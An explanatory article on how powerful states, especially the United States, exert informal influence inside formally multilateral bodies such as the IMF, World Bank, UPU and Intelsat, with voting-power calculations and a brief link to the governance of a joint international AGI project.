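# Informal dominance of leading states inside formally multilateral institutions

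## Formal control and informal influence in international organisations

An international organisation is a body that states create, usually by treaty, to do work that none of them can do well alone, such as delivering foreign mail or lending to governments in trouble. On paper, most of these bodies share control among their members, and each member has a vote, a seat, or at least a part in choosing who sits. But much research in political science finds that a few powerful states, above all the United States, often get what they want by means that are not in the rules. Informal dominance means that a powerful member decides the questions it cares about without a written right to do so. Scholars have long studied it in lending and security, and it has recently come up in proposals for governments to build advanced AI together.

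### The parts of an international organisation

The larger organisations have similar structures. Every member sits in an assembly, which meets infrequently. A smaller board handles ongoing business, and a permanent staff, the secretariat, prepares papers and carries out decisions under a chief executive. Some organisations also have a court. The United Nations Charter provides for a General Assembly of all members, a Security Council of fifteen, a Secretariat, an International Court of Justice and two further councils.

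The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has two main activities, according to its Independent Evaluation Office: monitoring its members' economic policies and lending to countries in financial distress. In return for a loan, the borrower must make policy changes, known as conditionality. Each member appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head, and the governors normally meet once a year. An Executive Board of 25 directors under the Managing Director handles day-to-day business. It meets several times a week and, according to the IMF, works largely from papers that management and staff prepare. A government that can reach the staff early can therefore affect a decision before most directors have seen the papers.

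The World Bank, which finances development projects in poorer countries, has much the same structure. Its 189 members share 25 executive directors, who decide on loans that the Bank's president proposes. The directors also select the president, according to the World Bank.

The UN Security Council deals with war and peace. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P5) and ten members (the E10) whom the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Few international bodies have comparable authority, since all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include sanctions and military action.

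How easily a powerful state can influence a decision depends on which part of an organisation makes it. In *Informal governance in international organizations*, the political scientist Randall Stone (2013) argues that courts are fairly well insulated from pressure, because judges must justify their rulings by legal reasoning and nobody regards lobbying them as legitimate. Executives with wide discretion are easier to influence. Stone places assemblies in between, because their members deliberate openly but a powerful state can still influence the agenda beforehand.

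### Ways of deciding

In *Voting rules in international organizations*, the legal scholar Eric Posner calls the variety of these rules "bewildering", though most of them combine a few devices. The simplest is one state, one vote. In the UN General Assembly, ordinary questions need a majority of those voting, while budgets, admissions and other important matters need two thirds. Weighted voting, used by the IMF and the World Bank, gives some members more votes than others, usually according to their contribution or use. A veto lets one member stop a decision that the rest want.

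The World Trade Organization (WTO) decides by consensus. A decision passes without a vote if no member present formally objects, and voting is only a fallback, according to South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026). Any of the 166 members can therefore hold up a decision. In February 2025, South Africa, Türkiye and several other members blocked a request from 66 members to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rulebook, according to Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*.

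Every voting rule involves trade-offs. Unanimity protects each member against the rest but slows decisions. Simple majorities allow quick decisions, which deters states that expect to lose. Weighted votes help to bring in powerful states, at some risk to weaker ones. These trade-offs come from *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. It estimates that, among organisations founded after the Second World War, around 45% use majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting.

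International organisations often make decisions differently from how their charters provide. Lockwood Payton (2010) observes that almost all organisations have written voting rules, yet many of them frequently decide by consensus. Formal votes are rare on the boards of the IMF and the World Bank. Voting power still matters there, because directors can work out who would win if anyone insisted on a vote. But a consensus decision leaves no record of who gave way or why.

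Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002), a study of trade negotiations, distinguishes two ways of reaching consensus that look identical in the minutes. States that bargain within the rules reach a consensus that leaves all of them better off, with roughly even gains. In power-based bargaining, states use leverage from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" the process, and the results are lopsided.

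### Formal power, informal power and outside options

In Stone's vocabulary, formal power consists of control rights written into an organisation's rules, such as votes, vetoes and seats on committees. At the World Bank, for example, amending the founding articles of the main lending arm takes 85% of the votes, and the United States holds 15.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which works for the US Congress. The other members together hold 84.51%, so no amendment can pass without American consent. Approving a project takes only 50%, so the United States can neither approve nor block one with its votes alone.

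Informal power is the ability to get a desired outcome inside an organisation by going outside its normal channels. A government might lobby the chief executive, or keep an awkward item off the agenda. Stone gives the example of the G-7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, Japan and Germany. Their deputy finance ministers have held conference calls before important IMF lending decisions, although the G-7 is not part of the IMF. Such methods have a downside, usually bad publicity. Powerful states are better at them because they have more information and easier access to key officials, and because other governments tend to avoid quarrels over matters they care little about. Smaller states sometimes use informal influence too.

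An outside option is what a member can get by acting alone, or with others outside the organisation. Stone calls this structural power when the option is attractive to that member and harmful to the others. It works best when the member never has to use it openly. The United States used it openly against the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that governs what post offices charge one another for delivering foreign mail. Richer countries paid higher rates than developing ones, and American officials complained that their postal service was subsidising large numbers of small parcels from China. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice of withdrawal. *United States Remains in the Universal Postal Union* (2020) recounts that the country planned to seek its own agreements with other countries and offered to stay if the problem was resolved.

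The leading state in an organisation is the member with the most resources and the best outside option on the issue at hand. This is often the United States, but the European Union has had to accommodate Germany and France.

Informal governance is the broader term. Stone uses it for unwritten rules and expectations that substantially modify or replace an organisation's formal provisions, and explains it largely as a concession that weaker members make to keep strong ones in the organisation. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, extend it to institutions that are informal from the start, such as the G20, and to the loose networks of experts and campaigners around formal bodies. Leading states' dominance of the IMF or the Security Council is informality within a formal institution, even if they sometimes exercise it through a club like the G-7.

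### Written privileges and shared preferences

Powerful states sometimes get their way through an institution's formal rules rather than through informal dominance. Article 2 of the UN Charter affirms the sovereign equality of all members, but Article 27 requires every substantive decision of the Security Council to have nine votes, including those of the permanent members. This gives each permanent member a veto. The veto is a very large inequality, but it is public, and every state accepts it on joining. A permanent member that vetoes a resolution is using the procedure as its drafters wrote it. Formal power is also at work when sponsors drop a draft resolution because they are sure a permanent member would veto it.

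The veto is also more limited than its reputation suggests, because it only lets a permanent member of the Security Council block a resolution. To pass one, that member needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members. Governments use informal influence to seek those votes.

Shared preferences are harder to rule out as an explanation. If the United States favours an IMF loan and the board approves it without dissent, American pressure might be the reason, but the other large creditors might also have wanted the loan. Stone thinks members can tolerate the IMF's wide executive powers only because the leading states in international finance have had so few conflicts of interest. If that is right, many apparent American victories at the Fund required no pressure.

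Unwritten rules do not always favour powerful states. In a study of European Union law-making that Stone summarises, Mareike Kleine found that governments routinely departed from treaty procedures to spare a government that faced serious trouble at home, but found no evidence that richer or larger states benefited more. Stone replies that these were routine laws with low stakes and that the eurozone bailouts might show a different pattern, which seems plausible. Still, Kleine's result shows that evidence of informal practices is not enough to establish that powerful states dominate.

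### A test for dominance

A decision counts as evidence of dominance, and is called an override, if the leading state wanted it, other members did not, and the formal procedure would not have produced it. The second condition excludes decisions that reflect common interests, and the third excludes those that the leading state obtained through privileges written into the rules.

The last of these is the hardest to establish, since it concerns something that did not happen. Exceptions to rules are the most promising place to look, because the rule shows how the organisation would have treated an ordinary applicant, which a researcher would otherwise have to guess. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone predicts that American influence over the IMF will be visible when the United States pushes for exceptions, and that the exceptions will go to important countries in urgent need of money.

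The test will miss some dominance, because governments conceal what they want and because there is no override to find if an organisation's staff never propose anything that Washington would dislike. A looser test would be worse, because it would detect dominance in every decision that a powerful state happened to welcome. The test must also allow for evidence against dominance, such as a leading state pushing hard for something and not getting it.

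The postal dispute shows that the answer can be mixed. A special congress of the Universal Postal Union met in Geneva in September 2019, about three weeks before the American withdrawal was due to take effect. The United States preferred a plan to let every member set its own rates at once, but the plan lost by 78 votes to 57, with China among its opponents. The next day the congress approved by acclamation a compromise close to the American delegation's second choice. It allowed countries that received more than 75,000 metric tons of letter post a year, and met certain other conditions, to start setting their own rates from July 2020. It also protected developing countries with little mail. The United States then rescinded its notice of withdrawal.

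The leading state lost a vote under an ordinary procedure and accepted the result, but the defeat did it little harm because it could soon set its own rates under either plan. The majority refused to give every member that freedom immediately. Peter Navarro, who led the American delegation, said that the deal had "more than achieved the President's goal" (Universal Postal Union, *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates*). The members had agreed on the old system only in 2016, and it is hard to believe that they would have rewritten it so soon without the threat of exit.

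However, the United States was not alone in wanting change. 57 countries had voted for its first choice, and the Union's head spoke of "many other disappointed countries". The case is good evidence that an outside option can force a revision, but weaker evidence of an override, because the formal procedure produced the deal and nobody can say how many members would have agreed to it anyway. Giving notice of withdrawal also does not reliably have this effect. American notices of withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and from a missile treaty with Russia led to no such renegotiation.

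### Why the question matters for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. A stricter definition, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also requires the AI to do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. In a joint AGI project, several governments sponsor and oversee the development of AGI. People who propose one look to earlier ventures as models, including the satellite organisation Intelsat and the physics laboratory CERN.

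One reason proponents want governments to develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) jointly is to stop a single country from controlling it. Forethought fears that a country in sole control could become a world dictatorship. It prefers a joint project to a purely American one partly because partners would constrain whichever country was strongest.

That advantage disappears if the partners hold formal rights but one member can still get its way whenever it cares enough. Forethought's own design would give the United States 52% of the votes and require wider agreement for major decisions. The other members would then depend on that requirement most when the United States had the most to gain from ignoring it.

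## Why weaker members accept a leading state's informal control

Nearly every state belongs to the IMF and the World Bank, although the United States is widely known to have more influence there than its votes suggest. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, argues that weaker members tolerate occasional American control because they get something for it. Stone treats this near-universal membership as the main difficulty for the view that international organisations are simply tools of the powerful. If the formal rules were only a "polite fiction", weak states would have little reason to join, and middling powers little reason to help pay. The opposite view, that the staff have escaped everyone's control, makes it hard to explain why governments gave them so much authority.

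What weaker members gain from accepting a leading state's informal control depends on whether they borrow from the organisation or contribute to it. Borrowers such as Argentina receive loans. It is harder to explain why contributors such as Germany take part, because they pay in, receive little private benefit and could fund development projects themselves. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, suggest two reasons: the organisation lets contributors spend the leading state's money as well as their own, and its staff are good at finding worthwhile projects.

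### A promise that a powerful state cannot make

Stone's argument starts with credibility. If a crisis makes an agreed rule very damaging to a leading state that has a good outside option, the state will use that option. The other members know this from the start, so they cannot believe its promise to follow the rules whatever happens, even if the government making it is sincere. A weaker state would gain less by breaking away, so its promise is easier to believe.

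Members can get around this problem with an exchange over time. The leading state gets temporary control of policy when its interests are strongly affected. In return, weaker states get a larger share of formal power in ordinary times than their resources would otherwise give them. According to Stone, governments rarely make this bargain explicit. They do not need to grant a powerful country informal influence, because it will find ways to use that influence unless the organisation's design prevents it from doing so.

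The formal side of the exchange is easier to see. When governments were designing the IMF, the chief American negotiator, Harry Dexter White, opposed giving members votes strictly in proportion to their money. He argued that this would give one or two powers control and "destroy the truly international character of the Fund", and he doubted that many countries would join. Malis and colleagues quote the passage as evidence that the Americans limited their own voting power to attract members.

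The exchange also requires broad agreement about long-term aims. Stone argues that the IMF's main shareholders all want careful economic management, open trade and market reforms, and that the Fund recruits staff who want the same. The shareholders can therefore leave the details of most loans to the staff. The shareholders disagree mainly about when to make exceptions. For example, the United States might want lenient terms for a friendly government in the Middle East, while other creditors care less about that government's survival. Each exception harms all the shareholders because it makes the IMF's conditions less believable to the next borrower.

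Overriding the normal procedure must have some drawback for the leading state, usually bad publicity. Without one, overrides would become routine and the weaker members' formal rights would be worth little. But if the drawback were too great, the leading state might withdraw, and the others would lose its money and cooperation.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers below are the leading state's yearly gains from each course of action, where c is the cost of an override. They are illustrative and do not come from Stone's model.

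| | Follow the rules | Override | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 10 | 11 − c | less than 10 |
| High-stakes year | 2 | 8 − c | 6 |

In an ordinary year, the leading state gets 10 from following the rules and 11 − c from overriding them, where c is the penalty for overriding. It therefore follows the rules only if c is above 1. In a high-stakes year, following the rules is its worst choice unless c is extremely high. It gets 8 − c from overriding and 6 from leaving, so it overrides rather than leaves only if c is below 2. The arrangement works only if c is between 1 and 2. The state would override the rules every year if c were 0.5, and would leave in the first high-stakes year if c were 3.

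Now suppose that the organisation stays the same but the leading state could get more elsewhere, so the value of leaving in a high-stakes year rises from 6 to 7.5. The cost of overriding the organisation must then be below 0.5 to keep the leading state in, but it must still be above 1 to restrain it in ordinary years. No cost meets both conditions, so the members can have either an organisation that the leading state overrides constantly or one that it abandons when the stakes are high.

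There is also a limit to how often weaker members will accept the leading state's overrides. Suppose a member gains 12 in an ordinary year and 2 in a year with an override, and would gain 9 a year outside the organisation. If overrides happen in a share p of years, its average gain from membership is 12 − 10p. It stays as long as this is at least 9, so it accepts overrides in at most 30% of years. If more formal power raised its gain in an ordinary year to 14, it would accept them in up to about 42% of years.

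Overrides can exceed this limit even if they are difficult enough that the leading state waits for a high-stakes year, because how often such years come depends on events. If four years in ten were high-stakes, the weak member with a limit of 30% would leave, even though the leading state had never overridden the rules over anything minor.

### Executive discretion and judicial delegation

At the IMF, the Managing Director decides which loan proposals go to the Executive Board, and the directors cannot amend them because the staff have already negotiated the terms with the borrower. This makes early access to the staff especially valuable. Stone compares the United States to a minority shareholder that controls a company by putting in more effort than the other owners. The United States has a large diplomatic service, and the IMF is in Washington.

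The board does little to correct this. In a talk reported by PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, Stone described a "norm of deference" under which most directors who oppose the American position abstain instead of voting against it. Around 100 representatives may be in the room, which makes confidential bargaining difficult, and many have no authority to make decisions for their governments. Stone argues that the board is weak by design. That may be right, though a board that represents every member could easily become unwieldy without anyone intending it.

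Judges are harder to influence, since they must give legal reasons for a ruling and lobbying them is improper. Members can anticipate this when they design an organisation. In Stone's account, they worry more that the strongest member will capture the staff than that the staff will escape control. They therefore grant wide discretion where they expect to agree and withhold it where they expect lasting conflict. Trade produces lasting conflict, and the WTO's adjudicators may only apply existing rules to disputes. European governments have given the EU substantial authority in areas where their interests are close, but only a limited role in foreign policy.

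Delegating to judges does not entirely remove the influence of powerful states. Malis and colleagues cite research suggesting that WTO and EU judges have sometimes softened rulings to accommodate these states. Stone notes that developing countries also resisted the WTO's more court-like procedure because they expected to lose most cases. Even judges who are immune to lobbying have to apply the existing rules, which strong states may have had the largest part in writing.

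### What the theory predicts

Stone expects American influence to appear in exceptions, and the 2008 article predicts that intervention will reduce the conditions on a loan, because its purpose is to do a favour for a friendly government. This would happen only when the borrower badly needs the IMF, since governments save their influence in Washington for such moments. In ordinary countries at ordinary times, IMF staff would decide. Stone's tests on IMF programmes from 1992 to 2002 support these predictions.

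There is also some direct evidence that the formal procedure works in ordinary times. In April 1978, the US State Department reviewed more than 500 loans that international financial institutions had voted on since January 1977. The United States had opposed 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 were approved, according to Malis and colleagues. This fits Stone's theory if those loans mattered little to Washington, and it counts against the view that the United States controls everything. The record cannot show what would have happened if Washington had tried hard to block the loans.

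A weakness of Stone's theory is that researchers can easily conclude after the event that the stakes were high whenever the United States intervened and low whenever it did not, and then no evidence could count against the theory. To test it fairly, they have to decide which countries and moments matter to Washington before looking at how the organisation treated them.

The theory also predicts more informality where power is more concentrated and where the leading state's interests are more volatile. If American outside options become less attractive, the United States should have to show more restraint to keep the other members' consent. But Stone warned in 2011 that the United States might instead be more tempted to intervene as its power declined, which would damage the organisations' legitimacy. He saw striking evidence that this had already happened at the IMF and the WTO.

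In *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, Verdier (2015) objects that Stone's theory applies only where one state is far stronger than the rest. Verdier asks how states of similar strength can rely on informal agreements when any of them might cheat, and answers that each can switch to another partner, so none risks being exploited for long. If so, informal security agreements should be more common when alliances are loose, and Verdier finds this pattern in the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and again after the Cold War. The objection limits the scope of Stone's theory more than it refutes it, but the theory is less useful for understanding an organisation with two or three members of comparable strength.

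### Go-it-alone power

In Stone's account, a weak member finds membership better than being outside. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber asks how being outside became so unattractive. Gruber's term "go-it-alone power" refers to a state's ability to proceed without the others. His chapter *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2004) gives most weight to actors that can remove the status quo from the available choices. Once a strong state and a few partners set up an organisation, the remaining states can no longer choose the world as it was before, and they join because being left out is now worse than joining.

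In the earlier illustration, suppose that the weak member had 9 before the organisation existed, but that the others' cooperation reduces the value of staying outside to 5. It will now accept overrides in up to 70% of years. If they happen in 60%, it gets 6 on average, less than it had originally but more than it would get by leaving.

Gruber's argument predicts that some governments will join organisations they wish nobody had founded, often after a smaller group has gone ahead. Stone would expect members to see the organisation as worth having, at least on average. Both accounts predict low rates of withdrawal, so those rates cannot distinguish between them. Whether a government opposed the organisation's creation before applying to join would be more informative. The two views overlap, since Stone's structural power includes the harm that a leading state's outside option does to others.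 Gruber's is bleaker because, on his account, continued membership is no evidence that a weak state has benefited.

### Domestic politics

Kleine's study of EU law-making offers an explanation that doesn't involve a leading state. As Stone summarises it, governments spare one another trouble at home because they want the same consideration later. This gives every government a reason to exaggerate its difficulties. Kleine argues that the presidency of the EU's Council, which passes from one government to another every six months, helps to separate real difficulties from false ones. The others can trust the government holding the presidency to broker a concession if it has nothing to gain from one, and if it would benefit, it leaves the issue to the next presidency.

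If this view is right, the beneficiaries should change as domestic troubles arise in different countries, and small states should benefit as readily as large ones. There should also be a trusted way to check whether a government really needs help. Informality should strengthen members' consent, whereas Stone expects it to strain that consent.

Domestic politics might also explain when the leading state intervenes. Kersting and Kilby, in a chapter that Westerwinter and colleagues introduce, argue that American presidents rely more on informal influence at the World Bank when Congress has different preferences, because giving aid directly is then politically harder than working through the Bank. If so, American influence should rise and fall with disagreement between the president and Congress, even when nothing has changed in the borrowing countries. Stone's theory does not predict this but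 could accommodate it, since a president who cannot get money from Congress has a worse outside option.

### Staff with their own aims

Other researchers give more weight to the people who work in these organisations. One theory is that staff want bigger budgets and wider responsibilities, and should therefore impose broader conditions on the borrowers least able to refuse. Stone's data on IMF programmes did not show this. Jeffrey Chwieroth argues that IMF economists favour countries whose senior officials trained in the same kind of economics department as they did. If so, they should favour these countries even when no powerful state cares about them, and IMF policy should change with recruitment. The IMF's position on controls over international flows of money, for example, followed opinion in leading economics departments with a lag of about ten years. Chwieroth also found larger loans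 for countries close to the United States, so staff preferences seem to add to American influence rather than replace it.

In a model by Malis and colleagues, staff care only about getting projects approved, and a failed proposal wastes their time and hurts their reputation. If the leading state holds a share a of the votes and approval takes half of all votes, a project it supports needs a fraction (1 − 2a)/(2 − 2a) of the other members' votes, while one it opposes needs 1/(2 − 2a). With a vote share of 16%, close to the American share at the World Bank, these fractions are about 40% and 60%. The staff therefore require less evidence that a project will help development before proposing it if the leading state likes it.

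The main difference from Stone is that this requires no lobbying. The leading state gets more of what it wants because the staff anticipate its position. The effect weakens once the staff are very good at judging projects, because the other members then follow their advice and the leading state's support matters less. In the model, the leading state may then prefer to leave the organisation. This result depends partly on the main version's assumption that the leading state cares only about a project's political value, although a version with mixed motives gives the same basic results.

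### Formal rules as an explanation

Some scholars explain a treaty's written rules by the problems that states need to solve, such as detecting cheating or making negotiations less burdensome. They expect a treaty's design to depend more on the type of problem than on the balance of power. Barbara Koremenos finds that this works for many treaties, but not for some that lack the enforcement clauses one would expect. Power helps explain why these clauses are missing, because strong states sometimes prefer to enforce an agreement informally.

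If formal rules matter in their own right, changing one should change what an organisation does, even if its members' power stays the same. Kevin Morrison studied such a change at the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that supports the poorest countries. In the 1980s, countries with a seat on the Executive Board received more of the Association's money than others. The Bank then began to base awards on staff assessments of each country's performance, and the advantage shrank and eventually disappeared.

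This is good evidence that a formal rule can reduce informal influence, but the rule removed the influence of developing countries on the board. The Association depends on periodic contributions from rich countries, and Stone reports that the United States and other major donors made theirs conditional on the reform.

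## Voting shares and real voting power: the IMF and Intelsat

Before attributing a result to informal power, researchers need to know how much formal power the leading state already had. Its share of the votes is a poor guide to its formal power, because a member with 40% of the votes may control nearly every decision or relatively few, depending on the majority required and how the other 60% is divided.

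### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A coalition is any set of members who might vote yes together. A member's score is the number of winning coalitions that would lose if that member left, divided by the total of these counts for all members, so the scores add up to 1.

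Suppose a body has four members, A, B, C and D, with 52, 18, 15 and 15 votes. If a decision needs more than half of the votes, A can pass it alone, and the other three cannot pass it without A. A therefore has all the voting power with 52% of the votes, because it is decisive in all eight winning coalitions and no other member is decisive in any.

Under a two-thirds rule A needs a partner, but any one of the others is enough, since A and B have 70 votes and A and C have 67. There are seven winning coalitions, and A is decisive in all of them. B is decisive only in the coalition of A and B, because in a larger coalition A would still have another partner if B left. The same is true of C and D. The counts are 7, 1, 1 and 1, so A has 7/10 of the power and each of the others has 1/10. B's three extra votes give it no more power than C or D. B, C and D can block A if all three refuse, but they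 cannot pass anything without A.

| Votes needed | A (52) | B (18) | C (15) | D (15) | Winning coalitions, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Two thirds | 7/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 7 |
| 85% | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 |

If a decision requires 85% of the votes, A needs B and either C or D, because A, C and D together have only 82 votes. B is now as powerful as A, with about a third as many votes.

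A can block everything under all three rules, yet its index falls from 1 to 3/8 because the index combines the power to block decisions with the power to get them passed. The sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring the two separately. Under the majority rule, A can make any of the eight losing coalitions win by joining it. Under the 85% rule, it can do this for only 3 of the 13 losing coalitions. A high threshold therefore protects a large member against decisions it opposes but makes it harder for that member to pass the ones it wants.

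The index unrealistically treats every coalition as equally likely, although governments have regular allies. If B, C and D always voted together under the two-thirds rule, neither A nor the bloc could pass a measure without the other. Each side would then have half the power, whereas B, C and D had only 3/10 between them when they voted separately.

### The American veto at the IMF

An IMF member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the money it must contribute to the Fund. Quotas also guide how much each member can borrow. The Fund measures them in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit based on a basket of major currencies. The American quota is about 83.0 billion SDRs, according to the IMF. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, puts the total for all members at roughly 476.4 billion SDRs, which makes the American share of quotas 17.4%.

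The American share of the votes is slightly smaller than its share of the quotas, because every member also receives the same number of basic votes. These make up 5.5% of all votes, down from 11.3% originally, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Civil society calls for a meaningful quota reform* (2023). On these figures the United States has about 16.5% of the votes. Basic votes help small members a little. Ethiopia, for example, has 0.06% of the quotas but 0.09% of the votes.

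Some major IMF decisions need 70% of the votes and others, including changes in quotas, need 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The members other than the United States together have about 83.5%, so they cannot change quotas without American consent. No other country can block such a decision alone, although Japan, China and Germany could do it together.

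Members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% in an amendment that took effect in 1978, when the American share was falling towards a fifth of the votes. This preserved a veto that the United States would otherwise have lost. However, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites calculations by Dennis Leech, who found that American voting power far exceeds the American share of the votes but falls steeply as the required majority rises. A falls in the same way in the table.

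The veto over quota increases is also a veto over redistributing votes. According to the Center for Global Development's *IMF Reform Proposals*, no member's quota can be reduced, so the only way to shift shares is to raise total quotas and give some members a larger part of the increase.

### Loans and decisions without votes

Ordinary loans need only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States cannot approve or block one alone. Its veto therefore cannot explain its influence over lending, including cases where the US Treasury steered particular rescue loans.

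The Executive Board usually decides without a formal vote. The chair looks for the "sense of the meeting", a position with enough votes behind it to pass if a director insisted on a formal vote. Directors who represent several countries must cast all of those countries' votes together. Ethiopia shares a director with other African countries, so its 4,459 votes support whatever position that director takes, even if Ethiopia's government disagrees.

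The directors can make some decisions without meeting. On a "lapse-of-time basis", staff send them a proposal, which passes on a set date unless a director objects. Above the board, the ministers of the International Monetary and Financial Committee advise on the Fund's direction. The committee takes no formal votes and generally works by consensus, according to the IMF's *Documents Related to the Fifty-Third Meeting*.

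### How Congress held up quota reform

The IMF reviews its quotas at least every five years. The fourteenth review, which governors approved in December 2010, roughly doubled them. It also moved 6% of quota shares from countries that members considered overrepresented to underrepresented ones, according to T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF*, a paper for a network of think tanks that advises the G20.

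President Obama's administration had helped negotiate the reform and supported it. But under American law the government needs approval from Congress to consent to a quota increase, and Congress did not give it until December 2015. Members could start paying their increases only after a related amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF. China and other rising economies therefore waited more than five years for votes that the Fund's governors had agreed to give them.

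The United States held up the reform through a threshold in the rules, so this was an exercise of formal power, not an override. It is also hard to describe as the American government getting its way, because the president wanted the reform and Congress was the obstacle. A veto can paralyse an organisation even when the government that negotiates there would rather not use it.

Congress used its approval to press for stricter rules on very large IMF loans, and the Executive Board tightened the rules in January 2016. The quota veto can therefore affect lending indirectly, through bargaining over general rules, but this is slow and of little use when a particular borrower is about to run out of money.

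The current reform is held up at the same stage. The fifteenth review left quotas unchanged. In December 2023, at the end of the sixteenth, governors agreed to raise every quota by 50%. The increases take effect only when members with 85% of total quotas have consented. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). They included China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. If every member except the United States consented, the total would reach only about 82.6%.

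The reform also requires agreement from lenders providing 90% of the New Arrangements to Borrow, a standby credit line from some members to the Fund that the reform would shrink. Lenders who had agreed by the same date provided 83.90% of that credit. The United States had not agreed to this change either.

This time, every quota would rise by the same proportion, so the United States would not lose voting power by consenting. The delay has done limited damage so far. IMF staff considered the Fund adequately resourced in October 2025 because most of the governments and central banks that lend to it separately had extended their loans.

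The Executive Board has repeatedly postponed the deadline for consent, a decision that requires only a majority of the votes cast. In May 2026 it moved the deadline to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress a month before that deadline.

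Progress on redistributing votes has been slower still. In its *IMFC Chair Statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025*, the Bretton Woods Project (2025) complains that members had promised possible approaches to a redistribution by June 2025, then put the work off until 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The group is a critic of the Fund, but its description of the result is fair. The Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April, contain no new shares. Members have agreed to work on a new quota formula but want to avoid "excessive change" for any country in a single review. Under the eighth principle, all members are asked to carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner". Ministers endorsed the principles the same month and called for the remaining approvals of the 2023 increase "with no further delay" (IMF, 2026).

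Small changes in the formula for votes could end the American veto, though any such change would need American consent. A group of 134 developing countries has asked for basic votes to return to 11% of the total, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026). With current quotas, this would reduce the American share of the votes to about 15.6%, just enough to keep the veto. The Bretton Woods Project had earlier proposed at least 20%, which would reduce the American share to about 14% and end the veto.

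### Intelsat's 1964 terms

The United States started with far more formal power at the satellite organisation Intelsat than it has ever had at the IMF, and later gave up much of it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts this history to recommend Intelsat as a template for an AGI project.

In 1962, Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a global satellite network with other countries. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. American officials kept the founding negotiations away from the UN, partly because they expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. They insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but recognised that they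 lacked the technology.

Intelsat's interim agreements of August 1964 gave members votes according to their expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American total. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as other countries joined, but a limit on the newcomers' combined votes kept it from falling below 50.5%. The United States could therefore decide alone whenever a simple majority was enough.

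Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them. On these decisions, the United States therefore needed some European votes during the first 60 days but none afterwards.

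The Banzhaf index can be used to estimate the effect of the 60-day rule, assuming that the Europeans always voted as one bloc and Canada, Australia and Japan as a second. For the first 60 days, the United States and the European bloc each had half the power and the second bloc had none. After that, although the voting shares had not changed, the United States had 3/5 of the power and each bloc had 1/5.

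According to Forethought, members in practice made most decisions unanimously. The Americans may have compromised to keep their partners happy, or the partners may have seen no point in opposing a country with a majority.

COMSAT also managed the network. It had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before governments signed the interim agreements, so at least one major decision came before any vote. The partners still benefited from the arrangement through returns on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and a chance to compete for contracts.

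### The 1973 terms

The temporary 1964 agreements required the United States to convene negotiations on permanent ones. These began in February 1969. A joint proposal from Japan and Australia became the basis for a draft, and delegates settled the text in May 1971. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the network. They also transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition lasting until 1979, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

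The 40% limit deprived the United States of its guaranteed majority, but how much power the country lost depends on the voting rule. In a hypothetical organization, one member has 40 votes and twelve others have 5 each. If decisions need more than half of the votes, the large member has about 83% of the power on the Banzhaf index, because at least eleven small members must agree to outvote it. If decisions need two thirds, it has about 31%, less than its share of the votes. Intelsat's actual votes were distributed differently, and a united European bloc would also have changed the balance of power.

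Losing COMSAT's management role may have mattered at least as much, because a manager influences what members vote on, whatever the voting rule.

### Why the United States accepted the loss

According to Forethought, the United States gave up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' bargaining position. By promising to renegotiate, American officials got an agreement quickly and on favourable terms. They also planned to keep the interim arrangements in place as long as possible.

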